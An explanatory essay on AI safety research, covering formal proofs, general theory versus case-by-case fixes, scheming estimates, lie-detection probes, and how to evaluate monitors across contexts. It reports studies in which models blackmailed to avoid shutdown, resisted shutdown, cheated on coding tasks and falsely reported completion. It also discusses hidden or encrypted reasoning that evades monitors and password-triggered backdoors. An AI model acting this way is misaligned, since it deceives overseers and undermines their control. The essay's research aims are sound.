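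AI already writes definitions in large numbers. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (2026), Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta used thousands of AI agents to translate textbooks into Lean. *MathAtlas* (2026) tests this skill on graduate-level mathematics and counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and has the same meaning as the original. Earlier tests of faithfulness had left out definitions. But in all this work, a person has already chosen the definition and AI only has to express it formally. In the earlier illustration, AI had to decide what deception should mean for the stock exchange.

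Even when several good definitions exist, a proof checker can't choose between them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, compares two definitions of an agent. In the first, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In the second, which comes from neuroscience, it chooses the policy with the lowest score on

expected surprise − expected information

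Here "surprise" measures how far the agent's observations differ from the ones it wants. An agent that wants a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. With a suitable utility function, minimising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected utility. The second term makes the agent value information in itself, while a utility maximiser wants information only if it helps with something else.

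Lean could verify theorems about both kinds of agent. To find out which definition better describes a particular coding agent, a researcher would have to observe it, for instance by checking whether it opens files that can't help with its task. The researcher could also find that neither definition fits.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight because people could rarely find one without it. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the ideas and teaching them to others. The medallists fear that producing true statements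 ever faster will crowd out this work.

The Riemann proof, released two months later, illustrates the gap. The computer-checked proof is complete, but the explanation for human readers is still unfinished. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with several AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

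Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that standards of understanding have changed before. The original proof that classified the finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb.

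An unreadable proof may be good enough for a guarantee about one fixed AI system, provided that people understand the theorem's statement and conditions. Understanding the proof becomes more useful when the system changes. If the new version breaks one of the conditions, a team that knows why the theorem holds may see that a slightly weaker guarantee is still true. A team without that understanding could ask AI to search for a new proof, which might be quicker, but it would first have to decide what to prove.

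### Cheap proofs for general theory

AI has also begun to produce results in general safety theory, including one about natural latents, which John Wentworth and David Lorell introduced. Levine describes natural latents as a first answer to the question of whether two minds that predict the world equally well must have concepts that translate into each other's. A latent is a hidden variable that helps explain what observations have in common. For instance, two photographs of a room may both be bright because the lights were on. Whether the lights were on is a natural latent if it accounts for the whole connection between the photographs and can be worked out from either one alone.

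Real latents meet these conditions only approximately, and some involve chance. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a good latent of this kind exists, there is also a good one without chance, but other researchers found an invalid step. In 2026, after about a month of work with language models, there was a Lean proof of a stronger version. For any two observations X and Y with finitely many possible values, it guarantees a variable Γ, computed from them without chance, such that for every latent V

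I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

The first term on the left measures the connection between X and Y that Γ doesn't explain. The other two measure how uncertain someone would be about Γ after seeing only X or only Y. The terms on the right are the corresponding errors for V. At first the constant C was 1,771, too large to be much use. Other people, also working with AI, soon reduced it to below 7.

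One participant in their discussion had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, before the proof appeared. They could show that the new proof also established that version, so there was no need to trust the AI's translation. But even a researcher who knows the subject and reads the formal statement can miss a mismatch. Another participant extended the result to more than two observations and was satisfied with the formal statement, but later noticed that it covered a weaker kind of latent than intended.

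Automation can also make a general theory easier to apply to particular cases. Levine gives an example from agent foundations about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic implies that two FairBots will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues formalised this type of reasoning in Lean and built an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for particular pairs of programs.

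The safety startup Resolution spent much more on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn that Farr and colleagues place in neither camp. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a researcher and AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan. The agents then formalised a major theorem that the theory relies on, which took about a week and an estimated $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory. The project resembles the collaboration Farr and colleagues imagined, with a person guiding capable math agents, but it produced an ordinary theorem that anyone can reuse.

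Making proofs easier to produce therefore doesn't by itself favour scaled specificity, because it helps general theory too. For both, the harder part is connecting the mathematics to a real system. A general theorem about deception would need one definition, which many people could examine, as they did with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Its users would still have to check that each new system meets the theorem's conditions. With live theory, 50 systems might need 50 definitions, and perhaps only one practitioner would read each closely.

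## Why might safety still need general theory?

Even if case-by-case work takes very little effort with AI, safety may still need general theory. People who think so usually point to situations where case-by-case work would be impossible, or where nobody could tell whether it had succeeded.

### Systems that nobody can test yet

Many safety researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They can't experiment on it before it exists, however much labour they have. In the 2026 forum discussion about agent foundations, one participant concluded that nobody knows whether most empirical safety work is relevant at all. Current models might not be even a rough guide to superintelligence, because AI could one day invent a new kind of AI.

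Even after such a system exists, nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world to see whether it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers need the AI to behave well on these inputs, but all their evidence comes from safe ones.

Carlsmith thinks experiments can still be useful. In another 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he points out that he can be confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it. Researchers could also study a superintelligence once it existed, unless it could take over immediately. It should be easier to contain one while only scanning its internals than while putting it to work.

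The example makes the problem look easier than it is. Carlsmith has presumably known many people who had access to knives, and nobody trained Bob to look harmless in tests. Developers have no comparable experience with superintelligences, and they can't rule out that training has taught one to look harmless in tests. They need some other reason to think that a superintelligence will resemble the systems they know.

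In his 2025 post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, so lessons from today's systems should remain relevant. He also doubts that a safety method that shows no sign of working on current models will work on later ones. Results from probes only partly support the resemblance between current and future models, since some probes worked on a model 70 times as large while others failed on a model of a different design. Resemblance may also not be enough, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

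In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI safety today to the early days of steam power. After a boiler explosion on a steam packet in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also asked for research into what would happen as pressures kept rising, and thermodynamics later supplied much of the answer. Hoogland compares today's guardrails and capability tests to the valves and pressure tests, and thinks AI also needs a general theory, as steam power needed thermodynamics.

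The comparison supports the idea that theory lets engineers work safely in conditions they haven't already tried. But the practical rules came first, and physicists had working engines and gas measurements to learn from, so this history is a poor precedent for completing a theory before anyone builds the machine.

### Is one model easier than all models?

Developers may not need a theory of every possible AI if they can be confident that the next one is aligned. IanWS, whose post started the forum discussion, imagined a treaty that freezes AI at its current level and allows a more capable model only once people are "sure" that it is aligned. With huge resources for checking that one model, practical safety research could provide much of that assurance. IanWS suspected that guaranteeing the alignment of a single model is much easier than solving alignment for all possible models.

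Another participant replied that it is currently almost as hard. A model might behave well in every test and wait for a real opportunity to do harm, and no behavioural test can rule this out for certain. Inspecting the model's internals might not help either, because the model could have encrypted its thoughts with a one-way function, which is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

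Testing alone can't prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless a prompt contains a particular password of 20 lower-case letters. There are 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, possible passwords, so even a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss the right one.

The reply is correct about proof, but it shows only that such a model is possible, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. General theory faces the same difficulty, because encrypted thoughts could hide that a model doesn't meet a theorem's conditions. A theorem would help more if developers could design a system to meet its conditions, but nobody knows how to do this for the kinds of models they train now.

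Proof may also be too high a standard. Barak notes that about one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, and airlines achieved this without proving that planes can't crash. But reducing deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold took 50 years, and investigators learned a great deal from the crashes.

### Failures that nobody can learn from

A serious enough AI failure might leave nobody able to investigate it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but if developers wrongly conclude that a very capable AI is safe, they may release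 it before anyone discovers the mistake. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where a mistake usually means that a training run fails and the team tries again.

Theory is attractive for such a problem because trial and error seems the wrong method. But theories can be wrong too, and without safe tests their mistakes are just as hard to find. For example, the proof of the power-seeking theorem is sound, but people still disagree about whether its assumptions fit any real AI.

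Carlsmith accepts that building a safe superintelligence probably requires deep understanding, but he asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors was impossible to check by experiment or formal proof. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions. Engineers needed testable theory like this, so their success doesn't support theories that make no predictions about systems people can study.

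Barak's answer is to make failures survivable. He compares AI safety to computer security, which relies on several layers of protection because any one may fail. He also stresses detection, and wants developers to always devote a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but a single method of attack may defeat them all if they share a weakness.

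The danger of an irreversible failure also supports slowing down at least as strongly as it supports doing theory. IanWS ranks regulation to prevent superintelligence far above both practical and theoretical safety work, at least until there are strong guarantees. Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if AI takes over much of the safety research, because that research would still need time.

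### Who says that a fix has worked?

If AI produces a different fix for each of 50 systems, someone still has to decide whether each fix has worked, which seems to require a standard that applies to all of them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable AI would do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. Researchers must then judge how much they can infer from each result about the system in question, and combine the results into one estimate of risk. Neither step has clear criteria, and people can be systematically wrong in such judgements.

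Combining the results is harder than it sounds. Take an invented example in which ten studies look for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. At the start, the developers think the model is as likely to be scheming as not. A model that isn't scheming passes every study, while one that is passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming is therefore

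(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%

But perhaps all ten studies rely on the same account of how models behave. Say there is a 10% chance that this account is wrong, and that a scheming model would then pass every study. Its chance of passing all ten rises to 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, and the probability of scheming becomes

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

This is about 90 times as high, even if the researchers ran each study perfectly and reported its result correctly. Using AI to scale up case-by-case work could make such links harder to notice, because 50 tests that look different may all come from one AI system and share its blind spot.

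Barak's post suggests that a common standard for AI could be a detailed specification instead of a theory. It would resemble the constitution, laws and regulations of the United States, which run to hundreds of thousands of pages, with courts settling conflicts between them. The AI would follow the specification exactly where it was clear, and elsewhere do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. This could set the same standard for a chat assistant and a group of trading agents without one definition that covers both.

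That is a good answer to what an AI should do, but a developer also has to know whether the AI will follow the specification in untested situations. Barak says nobody yet knows how to ensure this as reliably as a given use requires. Any such assurance needs some general knowledge of how behaviour carries over from training and tests to other situations, though not necessarily a theory of all agents.

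### Training on reasons

Anthropic has some experimental evidence about how alignment training carries over. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

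The researchers first used training data very similar to the tests. Claude generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by unethical means, and the team kept the transcripts where the AI didn't use them. Training on these helped surprisingly little. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The AI also behaved well in these transcripts, but it more often explained its ethical reasons.

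Another dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user faced the dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI had no opportunity to do anything drastic itself.

| Training data | Approximate amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
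| A larger set with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data achieved the same result as the large set with one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The quality of the advice data mattered greatly. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

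The more important difference appeared on a separate set of automated audits, where training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios like a test can therefore make safety harder to judge, because it removes misbehaviour on the test but leaves much of it in other situations.

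Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results concern particular models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The answers with better reasoning may also have differed in other ways. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training generalizes further than other training, because even the better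 training may not generalize far enough.

Kutasov and colleagues succeeded through careful trial and error, without a general theory. They tried many kinds of data on particular models and checked the results on tests unlike the training data. Claude learns general principles in training, such as "don't use private information to coerce people", but a general theory is something researchers know about a whole class of systems, such as a law for predicting which training data will make a model honest. With a theory, the researchers might have known in advance which data would work, and they might be able to predict when it will stop working.

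### A general law with a number to measure

Singular learning theory falls between the two older approaches because it combines a general law about how networks learn with measurements of particular models. Its central quantity is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. The other two quantities describe a region of possible weights, in other words one type of solution that a network could learn. L is the loss, or average error per example, of the best weights in that region. λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. An ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule gives each region a probability proportional to e⁻ᶠ, so it prefers the region with the lowest free energy.

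The learning coefficient, λ, depends on how precise a network's weights must be to keep the loss low. Suppose a network has a single weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², then w must lie between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴, w can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum grows in proportion to ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The second solution is simpler in the sense that its weight can be less precise.

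Older theory used half the number of weights in place of λ. By that measure, a network with billions of weights should fit its training data but do badly on new data, yet real networks do much better. Singular learning theory explains this by showing that their weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss, which can make λ far smaller than half the number of weights.

The preferred solution can change as the amount of data grows. In this example, a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a complex one has a loss of 0.09.

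| Solution | L | λ | F for n = 10,000 | F for n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.10 | 10 | 1,000 + 92 = 1,092 | 10,000 + 115 = 10,115 |
| Complex | 0.09 | 50 | 900 + 461 = 1,361 | 9,000 + 576 = 9,576 |

The simple solution has the lower free energy with 10,000 examples, but the complex one does with 100,000. Their free energies are equal at about 43,000 examples, where 0.01n = 40 log n. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n, so with enough data the more accurate solution has the lower free energy, even if it is only slightly more accurate.

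A safety team could test the model when it has been trained on 10,000 examples and find nothing wrong. By 100,000, the network might be solving the task in a different way, and the old results might no longer apply. The law implies that such a switch can happen, but predicting at how many examples requires L and λ for this model and these solutions. Applying the formulas for sorting algorithms also required facts about each machine, but a manufacturer can state the size of a cache, whereas researchers have to estimate λ from the network. Cheap AI labour could help them make these estimates, so theory and case-by-case work would support each other.

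However, the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks through many small adjustments. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and recommends checking the theory's predictions on real networks. The learning coefficient also measures complexity, not honesty. If an honest solution and a deceptive one fit the training data equally well, their nL terms are the same, and the one with the smaller λ has the advantage at any amount of data. Researchers would have to identify both solutions and measure them to learn which one that is.

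### Trusting the AI that does the work

Automated alignment researchers and live theory both rely on AI for work that people may not be able to check fully. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging work by its content and judging it by the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a good story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

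How well people can judge the content of research depends on its type. Some research can be judged by whether a score goes up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments or mathematics help to settle disagreements. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as they do about philosophy or the distant future, and disagreements tend to last. Carlsmith counts attempts to formalise agency, analyses of possible threats and overall strategies for safety as conceptual research, and worries most about evaluating AI's work there.

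Much general theory is conceptual research, which people would find especially hard to check if AI produced it. This counts against the view that the need for trust favours general theory. Lean can check the proofs but not the choice of definitions, and live theory has the same problem. An ordinary fix with a good experimental test is easier to trust than either kind of theory.

Carlsmith therefore suggests automating empirical research first and using it to find ways of checking the rest. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the right answers. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a debate between AIs helps people find errors they had missed. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still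 mark, to learn how it might do on problems that nobody can mark. He doesn't think this is circular, because people may be able to build an AI that does physics without first making much progress in physics, and the same could be true of alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, even about AI systems with no hidden goals. If people reward an AI for research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Some will also be mistakes a human would rarely make. An agent might, for example, name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors now, as Anthropic did when its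 research agents cheated, but this may get harder as the work becomes more complex.

Testing an AI on problems people can mark, as Carlsmith proposes, also doesn't establish that it will perform well on a harder task. To know that, researchers need either a way to check the harder task or an understanding of why good performance should carry over. Splitting the task into smaller questions may help, but Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods can't reliably combine answers that depend on shared assumptions, as in the example of the ten studies.

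Barak doubts that the plan will have time to work. He expects AI's abilities to improve unevenly, without a clear period when AI is an expert researcher but powerful AI agents aren't yet in wide use. By the time AI surpasses humans at safety research, people may already depend on AI in many places where it could do great harm.

If the AI might be scheming, the standard has to be higher still, because the AI could sabotage its research or withhold its best work. Carlsmith sees three ways forward. The first AI systems able to do this research might not scheme, developers might detect and prevent scheming, or they might check the work so rigorously that they could use it even if the AI were scheming. He finds the last option frightening and would want it to be temporary.

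Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor its written reasoning may miss more of what matters. Lindsey's team is responding with mechanism-based research, including monitors that examine a model's activations. To rely on such a monitor for the next model, the team would still need to know whether it works on that model. A theory that predicted this would be useful even if nobody ever found general laws of agency.

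## How should a study be designed if its results depend on context?

A team can more easily reuse an old monitor on a new model if the original researchers recorded the conditions under which it worked. Suppose the monitor is a probe, and the researchers recorded only that it "detects lies". When a developer later gives the model a memory tool, nobody has a reason to test the probe again, and it may stop working without anyone noticing. If the researchers had recorded that the probe caught 98% of lies from one version of one model in ordinary chat, the developer could see that the memory tool changes those conditions and would know which test to rerun.

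In Google DeepMind's work on shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority. That finding still stands, but it doesn't show that clear instructions stop models in general from resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind adds in a footnote that Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted despite this instruction. Researchers can later combine several narrow findings into a broad one if they all hold, but they can't recover the conditions behind a broad finding if the original study didn't record them.

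In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about AI risk assessments in general. Developers often don't document their assumptions, so outsiders can't check when a safety claim applies. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the whole assessment may be invalid.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the exact model, its stage of training, the scaffold and the intended use.
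2. Name the hazard. "The model lies" is too vague, but a team can look for cases where a coding assistant says a program works although its tests failed.
3. Choose a task that measures progress on this hazard, and try the simplest method first.
4. Change one layer of the context at a time.
5. Hold some contexts back until the method is finished.
6. Write down which changes would make the result expire.

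The first step can follow the practice of self-driving car engineers, who specify the conditions in which a car should work properly, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes defining operational design domains for AI in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

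The third step follows advice from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which calls the real aim of a project its North Star and the measurable stand-in a proxy task. For example, a team might want to detect deception in future models, which it can't study yet, so it tests whether a method catches current models lying about having faked a test. The proxy is good if success on it would convince the team that it had moved closer to the aim. Researchers should keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without advancing the aim. A lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

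Google DeepMind recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate. The scores of these simple methods then serve as baselines. An elaborate method that detects 90% of lies is less impressive if reading the model's written reasoning detects 92%. For open-ended exploration, the team suggests a limit of about two weeks, with at most one extension if researchers haven't found a proxy task. It also wants researchers to check their ideas against the model's behaviour. Showing that a steering vector increases blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature seems to represent awareness of being tested.

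One commenter objected that this way of planning discourages the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity. The objection is stronger for people looking for a general theory than for a team that has to decide whether a particular monitor works.

Holding some contexts back matters because a team that adjusts its method until it works in every context it can see has no independent test left. The held-back contexts should differ from the others in the way the team expects real use to differ, so a new scaffold is a better choice than more prompts in the old one. Once the team has used a held-back result to improve its method, it needs a fresh context for the next test. Even success there doesn't guarantee that the method will work in another context,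 because of the extrapolator's circle.

The last step can follow the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute, or who has access to the model, for example. They also agree to account for the software around the model, as far as they can foresee it. The team might miss a change if a provider updates a model without renaming it, so the team should also rerun a small sample of tests regularly.

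### One failure among six contexts

In this invented example, a team tests a lie-detection probe on three models, each in two scaffolds. In each of the six contexts, the team collects 100 honest replies and 100 lies and counts how many of the 200 the probe classifies correctly.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Scaffold with external notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% |
| B | 98% | 98% |
| C | 98% | 60% |

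The average is (5 × 98 + 60) / 6 = 91.7%. The probe works very well in five contexts and is not much better than guessing in the sixth, but a reader who saw only the average would probably think it worked fairly well everywhere. The average also gives all six contexts equal weight, though people may not use them equally. If 80% of real use is model C with notes, the probe will be right only 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 98 = 67.6% of the time, assuming the same mix of lies and honest replies.

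The study should also break down the 60% by type of error. The probe might have caught 20 of the 100 lies and passed every honest reply, or it might have caught every lie and wrongly flagged 80 honest replies. Either way, it would have judged 120 of the 200 replies correctly. In the first case it would let most lies through, and in the second it would raise so many false alarms that people would soon learn to ignore it.

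This example also shows a weakness of changing one layer at a time. If the team starts from model A in ordinary chat and changes only the model or only the scaffold, it tests four contexts, and all of them score 98%. The failure appears only when model C is combined with the notes, so the team has to test the combinations people will use. Changing one layer at a time is most useful for finding the cause of a failure after it appears. Here it shows that neither the notes nor model C alone is enough to make the probe fail.

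The team can reasonably claim that the probe classified 98% of test replies correctly for models A and B in both scaffolds and for model C in ordinary chat. It should report the 60% for model C with notes in the same sentence, and advise against using the probe in that setting. It should also name the versions it tested and say that the result no longer applies if a developer retrains a model or changes its tools.

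Next, the team could train a new probe on model C with notes. If the new probe scores well, the activations still carry the signal, but in a different form. If it also fails, part of the relevant reasoning may have moved into the notes, though the team may have too few examples or need a more complicated probe. To test whether the notes are responsible, the team could keep the scaffold but switch off the notes. If the old probe's score returns to 98%, the cause is probably the notes and not some other feature of the scaffold, such as its longer prompts. Once the team has a repair, it should test that repair on a scaffold it has held back.

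### When averages hide opposite effects

Real results can be just as uneven. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of a model and then combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

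On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change, a rise of 1 point, would mislead anyone deploying either model.

Gringras also found that map-reduce often changed the question. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, and when the scaffold split up a question, the copies usually didn't see the answer options. Question format alone makes a large difference. Models scored 19.6 points higher on the sycophancy questions when they answered in their own words, although part of that gap may come from the different scoring method. Another scaffold that gave every copy the whole question made no overall difference on multiple-choice items, with 772 of 1,100 answers passing both with and without it. The drop under map-reduce is therefore weak evidence that the models had become less safe.

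A study should also record its scoring method. Identifying refusals by keywords instead of using an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings in Gringras's study. Gringras also had to add new sycophancy questions because the original ones turned out to test factual recall, and kept the originals as a control.

The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, so most scaffolds may make little difference on average. But a developer deploys a particular model in a particular scaffold, and the sycophancy results show how far such a combination can be from the average. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model Gringras used to build the testing software, so an independent team should repeat the study.

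### Analysing the whole system

Even with a complete table of contexts, the team wouldn't know whether its probe prevents harm. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and their organisation, and that people often confuse it with a model's reliability. Safety engineers therefore analyse hazards, or potential sources of harm, in the setting where people use the system. They assess the risk of each hazard by combining the likelihood and severity of the harm.

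In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) recommends a four-step method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Suppose a company uses model A to repair programs, a probe checks the model's reports, and an engineer can block a release.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here a customer might lose data because the company released a program that had failed its tests.
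2. They map who or what controls each part of the system. The engineer controls releases and relies on the probe for information.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. The engineer might fail to block a bad release, block a good one, act too late, or lift a block too soon.
4. They work out how this could happen. The probe might miss a lie, the alert might arrive after an automatic release, or it might go to a mailbox nobody reads.

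A perfect probe would prevent only the first of the three causes in the last step. The analysis can therefore save a team from spending months improving a probe's accuracy when the alerts are the weaker part of the system. According to Mylius, the leading AI companies mention workshops and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the four-step method to the development and operation of AI.

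The results can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case divides one large claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For the repair assistant, the company might argue that the probe catches false reports, that alerts arrive in time, and that somebody repeats the tests after every update. The 98% result for model A would support only the first claim, and the company couldn't reuse it for model C with notes.

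Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Engineers also keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard and what they have done about it. Researchers whose results depend on context could use such a log to record when a result no longer holds.

### Criticisms of the engineering approach

A long safety case can give false comfort. Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review after Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. In a later speech, he used the term "paper safety" to describe how contractors had declared the aircraft safe in a large amount of paperwork that missed obvious risks (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

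Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, expects similar trouble at AI companies, because writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. The company would probably go ahead even if they couldn't find good ones. Greenblatt prefers risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence on both sides for independent experts to review. Greenblatt also gives the main argument against this, which is that developers should have to show that a model is safe, and that when evidence is scarce, readers may take a report that finds no compelling sign of danger as permission to proceed. A company could partly address both concerns by publishing its full table of contexts, including the failures, alongside whatever it argues.

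Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but criticise how AI researchers use them. Most work on AI safety cases focuses on the decision to release a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A similar safety case for AI would record decisions about training data and architecture as well as test results.

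Hazard analysis has a more basic difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail. That works much better for a reactor than for a model that can attempt almost any task. Khlaaf adds that some methods come from hardware, where parts wear out at random and engineers can measure how often. An average time between failures won't reveal that a model lies because of how a developer trained it. Unlike a hardware part, a capable model might also look for gaps in its safeguards. The four-step method avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require failure rates for each part, but its analysts can still overlook a hazard.

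Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can design for safety without knowing the use. This seems too strong if a developer can limit some dangers in every use, for example by making a model refuse to help build weapons. But knowing the use does matter, so an organization that adopts a model can carry out the six steps more fully than the model's developer can. A hospital, for example, can describe its own staff, software and patients, but the developer can't describe every customer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

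### Cost, chance and common standards

Specific studies can quickly grow large. With five training stages, four uses, three models and two scaffolds, a team has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 contexts to test. Software testers often reduce the number of tests by choosing combinations that include every possible pair of conditions. Here 20 contexts are enough to do this, and at least one of them would combine model C with the notes. However, these 20 could still miss a failure that requires three particular conditions.

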